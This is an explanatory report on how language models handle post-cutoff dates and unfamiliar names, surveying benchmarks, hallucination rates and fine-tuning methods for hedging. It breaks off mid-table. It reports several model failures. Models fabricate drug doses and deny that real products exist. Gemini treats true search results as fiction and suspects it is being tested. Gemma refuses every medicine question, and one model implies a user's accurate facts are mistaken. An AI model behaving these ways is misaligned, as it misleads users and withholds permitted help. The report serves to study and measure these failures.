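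For an assistant, what a model claims to know about the time after its knowledge ends matters more than how much GPT-5 underclaims about earlier years. The stronger models did well on facts from this later period. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of practically all of them, GPT-4o of 97% and DeepSeek-V3.2 of 96%. Only Llama-3.3-70B, which disclaimed 78%, often claimed to know facts it almost certainly hadn't learned. Researchers who need a clean test of forecasting have good reason to distrust these disclaimers, but a user asking about something recent would mostly get an honest "I don't know".

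Telling the models to assume an earlier date changed how often they claimed to know the outcome, but their accuracy barely changed. GPT-5's claims to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims instead rose from 37% to 46%. With the date set to December 31, 2020, GPT-5 again denied knowing Intel's stock price for the following month and "predicted" $55.51.

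Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with history in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* They told Llama-3.3-70B to ignore everything after a certain year and asked whether a later battle or war had ever occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time, and about 90% of the time when it first had to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years. A date in the prompt evidently influences how a model presents its knowledge, and the effect is more reliable when the model repeats the date before answering.

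### From share prices to product names

FinDendro shows that a model has no single effective cutoff, which matters for questions about drugs and products. Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ended in mid-2021 on prices and rates but in September 2023 on the news questions in LLMLagBench. Major news stories appear on thousands of pages, whereas few people write about the exact value of the yen in a given month. Similarly, a drug's existence may be written about more than its dose, so a model could know that a recent drug exists but be unreliable about its dose. A developer who wants a cutoff for drugs should measure it with dated facts about drugs, and the FDA's lists would be a good starting point.

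The good behaviour past the boundary may not carry over to questions that include no date, such as one about dimicillin. Every FinDendro question includes a month, so a model can disclaim an answer just by comparing that month with its cutoff.

Share prices and drug names also differ in what the model already knows about them. Intel existed long before any model's cutoff, and its price last month is a decent guide to its price this month. For a drug named after the cutoff, the model has no earlier value. It has only the doses of other drugs with the same ending, which is like having only the share prices of other companies.

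GPT-5's tendency to understate what it knows may not carry over either, because it was strongest for exact figures. GPT-5 answered 59% of share-price questions correctly but claimed to know the answer to only 5%. On Federal Reserve decisions, all four larger models' claims came much closer to their accuracy. A question about a drug's class is more like one about a Federal Reserve decision than one about a share price, and FinDendro can't show whether a model would understate its knowledge as much there.

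### Models that have the wrong year

An assistant that knows its exact cutoff can still give wrong answers if it treats the cutoff as the present. In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which could search the web, where to see the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had been in cinemas since December. Because it had the year wrong, Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet. It gave the date as February 12, 2023, but told the user to wait about ten months for a release on December 16, 2022, and then insisted that the year was 2022.

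Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake almost three years later. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that Andrej Karpathy tried the model the day before its launch in November 2025. Its main training data ended in 2024, and it rejected his statement that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, it called them fakes and listed their supposed "dead giveaways". Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

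Search didn't always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post about using Gemini 3.0 Pro at work, quotes the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. When the user asked about leading language models, the search results mentioned GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, but the model called them "speculative" and "fictional" in its reasoning. In another case, the prompt correctly gave the date as February 12, 2026, and the model took this as further evidence that it was being tested on an invented scenario. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the user might never have noticed. But a model that regards true search results as fiction has a weak basis for answering questions about a new drug.

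*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, posted in the week of the launch, describes the same behaviour. The user gave the model a nonfiction article about recent events to edit, and the model concluded in its reasoning that it was dealing with "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

One plausible explanation is that, in text written before 2025, nearly every passage set in late 2025 was a forecast or a story. A model trained on such text learns that association, so it treats a true date in late 2025 as a sign of a forecast or a story. Developers would have to train the model not to do this, since a more accurate date in the prompt would only strengthen that impression.

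A model given no date in its prompt has to assume one, and the end of its training data is a poor choice. In March 2027, halfway through GPT-6 Astra's first year of service, its stated cutoff will be more than ten months old. A model should therefore guess that most of a year has passed since its cutoff. If it is also wrong about the cutoff, the errors add up. Claude Sonnet 4 placed its cutoff eight months too early, and a model that did the same and took that date for the present could be well over a year behind.

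Whether the model gets the date depends on the product. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the web app but kept giving May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user replied that the web app gives the model tools for looking up the date.

### The date in the hidden prompt

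Developers of open models usually supply the date through a chat template, which is code that formats each request and places hidden text before the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh examined the templates of six such models in *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026). All six print a knowledge cutoff with the current date below it, and five take that date from the computer's clock.

The researchers tested how much the line giving the date affects answers that have nothing to do with dates. They gave the models tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, and changed only the date, using dates between 2024 and 2026. Changing from one date to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Overall accuracy moved by only about 2 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of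 the answers, about the same as processing the questions in smaller batches.

Most of this is probably noise, because almost any small change to a prompt alters some answers. Still, a developer who compares an assistant's hedging on two different days may see differences caused only by the change in date.

Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million possible dates for the ones that disrupted each model most. For the two Llama models, some of these dates cut accuracy by as much as 36.5 percentage points, largely because the models refused to answer. When told that it was July 1, 1963, Llama-3.2-3B objected that this was "not a valid date" because it came before the birth of the computer. Moving the stated cutoff to before 1963 removed most of the loss, so the model seems to compare the date with the cutoff, though crudely at best. A stated cutoff in the year 3000 also removed about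 half of the loss, even though 1963 still came before it, and other damaging dates, such as one in 3846, came after the stated cutoff.

None of the dates from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy, and a missing date is a more realistic danger than one like 1963. The templates for Granite and Mistral drop their date line when a developer writes a system prompt, as most companies do. Llama 3.1's template sets the date to July 26, 2024 unless the developer's software supplies one. In a product that uses this default, the approval dates of all 92 novel drugs that the FDA approved between January 2025 and October 9, 2026 would be in the future.

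## What models say about unknown names, and how to test it

Users see only a model's reply, not what its activations register about a name. Researchers usually test replies about unknown names by inventing some. If no drug called dimicillin exists, a model must have made up any dose it gives, so researchers can tell the reply is wrong without looking up a correct answer.

### Invented shops, species and medicines

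In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models about two sets of invented names. They made the first set by swapping words between real names of medicines, animals, plants and bacteria, and kept 2,000 of each kind that were missing from large reference lists. For the second, they had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and used web search to remove names already in use. Because models tend to recognise names they invented, two models proposed each batch, a third combined the proposals, and the three swapped roles between batches.

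The main measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the test, accepted 2.3% of the businesses, events and brands, while GPT-4o accepted 18.7% and Mistral 7B 78.0%. They accepted 11.5%, 65.9% and 94.7% of the swapped names. All 13 models did worse on these, perhaps because an invented species looks like thousands of real but obscure ones.

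Most models were more careful with medicines than with other swapped names, probably because developers train them to be cautious about medical questions in general. GPT-4o accepted 21.8% of the invented medicines and 91.4% of the invented bacteria, while Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 10.8% and 93.6%. Google's two Gemma 2 models accepted none of the invented medicines, but only because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented. A test needs to include real names as well as invented ones to distinguish such a refusal from good judgement.

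Models may have the most trouble with half-familiar names. According to the appendix to *HalluLens*, models accepted invented businesses and events most often in moderately well-known places, and less often in famous or obscure ones. One sentence in the main text gives the opposite result, but the explanation that follows it fits the appendix. Bang and colleagues suggest that models have learned enough about famous cities to detect that a business is missing, and so little about obscure ones that they decline to answer.

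### Sixty thousand names from spare parts

Jung and Gonen built a much larger collection, *PhantomBench*, which contains 62,411 names. Of these, 36,901 are terms, such as the name of a disease or a branch of chemistry, and 25,510 are entities, such as a particular festival or battle.

To invent a term, the software cuts real words at common prefixes and endings and joins the pieces. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Some invented terms consist entirely of real words, such as "levamisole dermatitis". To invent an entity's name, the software combines a phrase that recurs in many real names, such as "Battle for", with a distinctive word from another name, such as "Wagner".

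This produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and rejected the 31,001 that appeared at least once. They then removed some of the entities that repeated the same phrase too often. They also had a model with Google search look for 2,260 of the final names, and it reported that 4.6% existed. Close variants of 6.9% appeared in Dolma. Leaving out either group hardly changed the results.

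Two human raters found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real terms, but rated the invented entities less specific than rare real ones. A model may treat a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" as odd for reasons that wouldn't apply to a new phone.

### Does it exist, or what does it mean?

The researchers asked whether each name exists, what it means, when it appeared and where it comes from. For some terms, they also asked about the origin of the word, its uses and its relation to other concepts. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each reply abstained, and counted any reply that didn't as a fabrication.

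Six widely used open models answered questions about the full collection. They fabricated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether a thing existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The fabrication rate varied even more between models. Averaged over the four kinds of question, it was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The table shows the percentage of fabricated replies about 1,060 invented terms. Jung and Gonen tested 23 models in total, most of them on smaller samples.

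| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it appear? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

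Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the table, fabricated more than six times as often when asked what a term meant as when asked whether it existed. Asking what a term means assumes that the thing exists, and the model tends to answer as if it does. Most real questions make the same assumption. A patient asks for the dose of dimicillin without first asking whether there is such a drug, so a developer who tests only the existence question will underestimate how often the model fabricates in real use.

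The low figures for dates and places are harder to interpret because a model can reply that a term has no particular date of origin while still treating the term as real, and the researchers' more detailed scheme counts that reply as an abstention. The researchers also found that questions about uses, word origins and related concepts led to more fabrication than questions about dates or places, possibly because almost any answer to them sounds reasonable. A dose question presupposes that the drug exists but calls for an exact figure, so it isn't clear which group it would resemble.

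Across seven open models, fabrication was somewhat more common for invented names to which a language model assigned a higher probability and for those that closely resembled the real names they were based on, though the correlations were only about 0.2. The invented drugs in *What's in a Name?*, which have real drug-name endings, are an extreme case of such resemblance.

### Size, reasoning and medical training

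Larger models didn't reliably fabricate less. In the Qwen3 family, fabrication about terms fell as the models grew to 14 billion weights, then rose again at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B fabricated meanings almost twice as often as Llama 3.1 8B, but the two differ in version as well as size, and version seems to matter. When Bang and colleagues tested both versions of the 70B model, Llama 3.1 accepted 24.0% of invented names on average and Llama 3.3 accepted 40.8%. The lowest rate they found was 6.9%, in the 405B model. How a developer trains a model to behave as an assistant may therefore matter more than the model's size.

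Models that reason at length before answering did well when asked whether a term existed and poorly on the other questions. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B fabricated in 4.1% of replies to the existence question and 54.8% of replies about what a term meant. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models fabricate more, but they didn't compare any of them with a non-reasoning version of the same model.

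More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS. At the medium setting, its rate for meanings fell to 41.0%, and its rate for places fell from 72.7% to 43.9%. But at that setting the model often ran out of space before answering. It finished only 80% of the questions about meaning and 25% of those about places, and the researchers excluded the rest. The improvement may therefore partly reflect which questions it finished.

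Extra medical training reduced fabrication in one model and increased it in another. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B fabricated information in 47.2% of replies, compared with 90.1% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B, a medical version of Mistral 7B, fabricated more than the original, at 76.0% against 66.8%. A legal version of Mistral also fabricated more than the original on invented legal terms, at 89.7% against 63.8%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model will flag an unfamiliar drug name.

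### From invented names to rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to test because few people know the right answers. They compared invented names with rare names, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common names, which appeared at least 500 times. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.777 between the abstention rates for invented and rare names.

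The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names. The researchers sorted the abstentions into types, such as admitting ignorance, suggesting another name or asking for context. They then measured how much the mix of types differed between two groups of names, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap. The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare names, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

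This is good evidence that models treat the two groups alike, which fits the probe results on obscure and invented athletes. Models could still fabricate more often about one group, since two rates can rise and fall together while one stays higher. The comparison also doesn't include names that appeared after the models' training cutoff.

### Why invented names reward denial

The judges in *HalluLens* and *PhantomBench* mark an answer about an invented name as correct whether the assistant says that no such thing exists or that it doesn't recognise the name. An assistant that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would therefore get a perfect score on the invented names, as would one that always said it didn't recognise them. But if a patient asked about a drug approved after the training cutoff, only the first assistant would wrongly say that the drug doesn't exist.

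If a test asks whether an invented name exists, a flat "no" is the most accurate answer. A developer who selects models by their scores on such tests may end up favouring the ones that most confidently deny that a name exists.

AI assistants sometimes deny that real things exist. T3's *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists* (2025) reports that ChatGPT "point-blank refused to acknowledge" the release of the iPhone 16, which Apple had launched in September 2024. This is one journalist's experience, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

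A hedged answer can also wrongly suggest that the user is mistaken. *SEAT* (2025), a paper on teaching models new facts without weakening their ability to abstain, includes a model's replies to questions about real events after its cutoff. When asked whom the American envoy Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on April 11, 2025, the model said it wasn't aware of such a meeting and that the user might have "incorrect or incomplete information". Witkoff did meet Vladimir Putin that day. A test that checks only whether the model abstained would count this reply as a success, even though it casts doubt on a real event.

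### Tests on real new things

Several studies have tested models on real events from after their cutoffs. *TiEBe* (2025) asked about notable events from 2015 to 2025 and found that accuracy dropped and most models refused more often on events from 2023 onwards. One model, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually often on events from before its cutoff, an error that a test with only new events would miss. But news questions, like those of Pęzik and colleagues, give a model more clues than a bare product name does.

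Software is the closest thing to a product that researchers have tested in this way. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested how well models write code for different versions of popular Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. For functions that changed between versions, most models were less accurate on newer versions, while their accuracy on unchanged functions stayed almost level. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) collected changes, including new functions, from the release notes of versions published after December 2023 and tested whether models could follow documentation that explained the changes. Neither study measured whether models hedged.

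Models also make up software version numbers. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) checked the library versions that models specify when they write code. Of the invalid ones, 92% (2,757 cases) followed the library's usual numbering but did not match any release. Several models also gave the numbers of real versions released after their training cutoffs, apparently by guessing the next number in the series. As with processors and graphics cards, a plausible number may be real or invented.

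Users often don't name a version. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found six conversations in which people asked for code that used the "latest" version of a library. In three, the model mentioned its training cutoff but still offered suggestions. In another conversation, a user ran into errors, worked out that the library version was outdated and gave the model a link to the official documentation.

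None of these studies reports how often models deny that a new product exists, hedge, or make up details when a user names it. Researchers don't seem to have published such a test for newly approved drugs either, although the FDA's public lists would make one fairly easy to build.

### A test with four sets of names

A better test would ask each model the same questions about four sets of names. For drugs, the sets could look like this:

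| Set | Example | Good reply to a question about the dose | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ampicillin | The correct dose | Hedging, wrong dose |
| Rare | An old drug sold in two countries | The dose if the model knows it, otherwise a hedge | Fabrication, denial, needless hedging |
| Post-cutoff | Utebzi, for a model with a 2025 cutoff | A hedge that allows for a new drug or a misspelling | Fabrication, denial |
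| Invented | Dimicillin | The same hedge | Fabrication, unsupported denial |

The last two sets should get the same reply because a model without search has no more reason to deny that dimicillin exists than to deny that a drug approved last month exists. The test should record denials in both sets and report them separately from hedges.

As in the test suggested earlier for probes, the names in every set need the same mix of endings. They should also be similar in length. Matching the names also helps check the test. If a model hedges far more on invented names than on post-cutoff ones, either the invented names look artificial or some of the post-cutoff names appeared in the model's training data.

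Some questions should assume that the thing exists, because those caused the most trouble in *PhantomBench*. None of the questions should contain a date unless the developer wants to measure how much a date helps.

Human raters should check the scoring, because sorting replies into types is harder than deciding whether a model abstained. When three people sorted replies into Jung and Gonen's types, their agreement was only 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judging model did about as well, at 0.42. Jung and Gonen also had no separate type for denial.

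### Finding out what a model knows

To separate familiar from rare names, a developer has to measure how well models know each one. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* provides a score for this called NameRank. The researchers gave 36 models the names of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other things, each with a short description, such as a person's job and field. They asked for about 150 words on each, or the reply "unknown". Another model graded the answers, giving credit only for a true, specific fact that couldn't be guessed from the description.

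A name's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that earned credit for it. Well-known machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, computer science professors 0.55 and gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. Invented people and tools scored about 0.01.

The low score for invented names means that guessing rarely earns credit, so a high score for a real name is good evidence that models know it. It doesn't mean that models rarely fabricated, because a made-up biography and an honest "unknown" both earn nothing, and some of the models never answered "unknown". A developer could apply the same method to drugs, choosing familiar names from the top of the range and rare ones from near the bottom. The same judge should score all of them, because judges vary in strictness. On one sample of replies, Gemini gave credit to 57% and GPT-5.1 to 42%.

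Asking a model what it knows would take less work. The same researchers showed three leading models 3,350 pairs of names and asked which of the two each model knew more about. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one the model knew, the models chose the invented name only once. Between real names, a model mostly chose the one more widely known among all 36 models. Among names the model knew, its choices had almost no relation to how well it had described them.

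NameRank averages over many models, so the four-set test also needs to establish what the model under test knows. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle information that conflicts with their knowledge, has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. It first asks each model every question without supporting text, which shows which answers the model already has without inferring this from dates.

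The half-year gap between the two groups of events in *FutureBench* is also a sensible precaution, because models sometimes have information about events after their stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onwards. When a prompt stated that its knowledge ended that month, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15, which the two governments had announced only a week before. A developer should therefore leave a margin of several months after the stated cutoff before counting a name as new.

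For new drugs, brand names such as Utebzi are safer to test with than generic names, which often appear in print much earlier. The developer should still search older text for the brand names.

When testing how a model handles an unknown name, the choice of question matters as much as the choice of name. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used a model to judge false claims about recent events. The researchers first asked the model what it knew about each event, then dropped 12 events it reported knowing about and kept eight. Yet the model reported that general knowledge was enough to refute 122 of the 240 false claims they then used. These self-reports may be wrong, but a model could similarly answer some questions about a new penicillin from what it knows about the class. Asking for the drug's dose or approval date is a better test, because the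 class doesn't determine either.

### How large the test must be, and how long it lasts

New drugs are scarce, but the FDA's 84 approvals in eighteen months would make a usable post-cutoff set. If a model hedged on 80% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. With only the 26 drugs approved between GPT-6 Astra's cutoff and its launch, the margin would be about 15 points, too wide to separate most models. Developers could add brand names from other countries, or use phones and software versions, which are released far more often.

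The sets also go out of date. The next generation of models will have trained on text about this year's new drugs, so testers will have to move those names to the familiar or rare set and replace them with newer ones.

Invented names don't stay useful for testing either. Once published, they can end up in training data. *What's in a Name?* asks that nobody train models on its invented drug names, but developers who collect web pages in bulk may include them unintentionally. An invented name can also become real, as the Ryzen 9 9950X3D did two years after Tom's Hardware used it to trick chatbots. Bang and colleagues reduce these risks by generating new names for each run, and Jung and Gonen plan to release their software so that others can do the same.

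### Measuring selectivity

Suppose model A hedges on 80% of new names and 10% of familiar ones, while model B hedges on 95% and 60%. Model B looks better on a test that contains only new names.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, 100 about new names and 900 about familiar ones. A hedges on 80 of the new names and 90 of the familiar ones, while B hedges on 95 and 540. B therefore catches 15 more new names but hedges needlessly on 450 more familiar ones. The name is new in 47% of A's hedges but only 15% of B's, so B's users have good reason to start ignoring its warnings.

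A standard measure of how well someone tells two groups apart is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). For hedging, it is

d′ = *z*(hedge rate on new names) − *z*(hedge rate on familiar names)

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1. For the two models, the calculation is:

- Model A: *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.10) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12
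- Model B: *z*(0.95) − *z*(0.60) = 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39

B hedges more often but is worse at distinguishing the two sets. A model that hedged equally often on both sets would have a d′ of 0, whether it hedged on everything or on nothing.

Unlike a simple difference in rates, d′ separates discrimination from general caution. It assumes that each name produces some level of doubt in the model, that these levels follow bell curves of equal width for new and familiar names, and that the model hedges when doubt passes a threshold. If so, lowering the threshold makes the model hedge more on both sets but leaves d′ unchanged. If a developer made A cautious enough to hedge on 95% of new names, as B does, A would hedge on about 32% of familiar ones, roughly half of B's rate. On the same assumptions, the two d′ values correspond to AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.84.

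The formula fails at rates of 0% and 100%, where *z* is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hedges and 1 to the number of questions before calculating each rate. d′ also doesn't distinguish a hedge from a denial, so a developer needs to report denials alongside it.

Bang and colleagues don't calculate d′, but their results allow a rough estimate for models from 2024. Besides asking about the invented names, they asked 5,000 short factual questions based on Wikipedia and recorded how often each model declined to answer. The table uses each model's average over the two collections of invented names.

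| Model | Abstained on invented names | Declined Wikipedia questions | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 0.2 |

Llama 3.1 405B scored best on invented names, but by this estimate GPT-4o was better at telling real names from invented ones. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 87% of invented names, but it also declined almost as many questions about real things, so its apparent caution was hardly selective.

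These estimates are probably unfair to the more cautious models. Many of the Wikipedia questions asked for obscure details, and a model should decline to answer when it hasn't learned the detail. When Llama 3.1 405B answered, it was wrong 27% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-4o, which suggests that some of its refusals were justified. To avoid penalizing justified refusals, a developer would have to limit the familiar set to facts that each model has already recalled correctly.

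## Whether hedging on unknown names can be trained without hedging on everything

If an assistant invents a dose for dimicillin, a name it doesn't know, its developer can train it to hedge instead. But the assistant may then also hedge about drugs it knows, such as ampicillin. Whether this happens depends a good deal on which training examples contain a hedge. Experiments on ordinary assistant training show why.

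### How ordinary fine-tuning can teach fabrication

To turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect thousands of questions with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The people or programs that write the answers rarely check whether the model has already learned the facts in them. If an answer gives the dose of a drug the model never learned about, the training teaches the model to state a dose it has no basis for.

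Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They collected 170 of the model's answers to each question, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. Then they fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

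The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had memorised them all and had started to get other facts wrong. When the training set held only unknown facts, accuracy on facts the model had known very well fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without drawing on its existing knowledge.

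*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in smaller open models but explains it differently. The researchers taught models facts about made-up names, some of them realistic, such as "Bergadena", a city they placed in Greece, and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning about the realistic names led to mistakes about real cities like Milan, while learning even a million facts about the codes did almost no harm. If fine-tuning had just taught the models to guess, both kinds of name should have done equal damage. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names.

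Both explanations could be right, because they concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues measured how many facts a model lost, which doesn't show how it answers about names it never learned. Their result is still a warning against updating an assistant by fine-tuning it on new drugs. Training on the dose of a new penicillin might disrupt the model's recall of older penicillins whose names have the same ending, though they didn't test drugs. They reduced the loss of facts from about 15 percentage points to 2 by penalising the model for drifting from the predictions it made early in fine-tuning.

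The best evidence on unfamiliar questions comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of a set of trivia questions. The first version gave the correct answer to every question. The second replaced the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had done badly before fine-tuning. The third had the same number of "I don't know" replies, but on randomly chosen questions.

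As the test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second replied "I don't know" more often. The model with random labels gave that reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice version, the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C, and the model tended to choose B or C on other unfamiliar questions. So a model's reply to an unfamiliar question tends to resemble the replies to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

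### The sort-and-train recipe

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Many later versions replace the correct answer with "I don't know" when the model had been wrong.

For drug names, the recipe would go like this:

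1. Collect real drug names, from famous to obscure, with reliable answers about each drug's class and dose.
2. Ask the model each question many times, in several wordings, and mark its answers.
3. Sort the facts into those the model reliably gets right and those it fails.
4. Write a plain answer for each fact it knows and a hedged reply for each one it fails.
5. Fine-tune the model on both kinds of reply together, then test it on names that were in neither group.

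The developer should sort individual facts about a name, rather than the name as a whole, into known and unknown. A model may always get the class of an obscure penicillin right, because the name ends in "-cillin", and always get the dose wrong. The training reply should then give the class and hedge on the dose. If the developer asked only about classes, the drug would be classed as known and the model would learn to answer any question about it without hedging.

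The number of attempts also affects which facts count as known. If the model gets only one attempt at each question, as in R-Tuning, a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The same can happen with hundreds of attempts if the developer adds a hedge only when every answer is wrong. Facts that a model gets right only some of the time are worth keeping as unhedged answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on these facts gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts the model always got right.

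They also tried the recipe itself, on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered every test question and got 43% right. When the researchers replaced the training answers for unknown facts with "I don't know", the resulting model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Out of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong ones from 57% to 22%, so about one right answer was lost for every five wrong ones avoided.

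Hedged examples may have little effect if the plain answers in the same training set still contain facts the model can't recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, broke long training answers into single claims and tested whether the raw model, Qwen3 4B, could recall each one. They then built three training sets, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model could recall all of the factual claims in the first set's answers, half of those in the second and none in the third.

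After training, each model was asked for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on known claims declined 214 times, the one trained on an even mix of known and unknown claims 13 times, and the one trained on unknown claims 4 times. Their training sets contained the same number of refusals, so the difference came from the other training answers. The answers in the unknown-claims set also contained somewhat fewer facts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A developer who adds a few hundred drug questions with hedged answers to an ordinary training set may therefore see very little hedging.

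### When a guess is worth making

Sorting facts into known and unknown leaves out how sure the model is and how much a mistake would cost. Kalai and colleagues, whose argument about tests that reward guessing came up earlier, propose a score that takes account of both. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

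*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). Suppose a model is 80% sure of a drug's class and 30% sure of its dose.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score for the class | Expected score for the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 |

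With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should guess both the drug's class and its dose. With a penalty of 1, it should give the class and withhold the dose, which is the reply a patient needs. With a penalty of 9, it should withhold both. A wrong dose does more harm than a wrong class, so a developer could use a penalty of 1 for questions about class and 9 for questions about doses.

Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the user and the product. They suggest instead that each test question state the confidence required to answer and the matching penalty for a mistake. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

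The rule works only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right and also determines whether it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how confidence affects whether Gemma 27B answers. With no threshold in the prompt, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. That threshold is right when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.6, which is far too low a penalty for questions about drug doses. When the prompt stated a threshold, Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight and abstained somewhat more than it should have.

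### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can train a model directly on a score like this. In one common form, the model writes a group of replies to each question and a grader scores them. Training then makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Suppose a model writes two replies about dimicillin, one with an invented dose and one that abstains. If the grader gave −1 to everything except a right answer, both replies would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. With the three-way score, abstaining scores above the average of the two and becomes more likely. For ampicillin, one reply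 might be right and the other abstain, in which case abstaining scores below the average and becomes less likely.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without search, averaged over four sets of factual questions. Training used questions from only one of these sets.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
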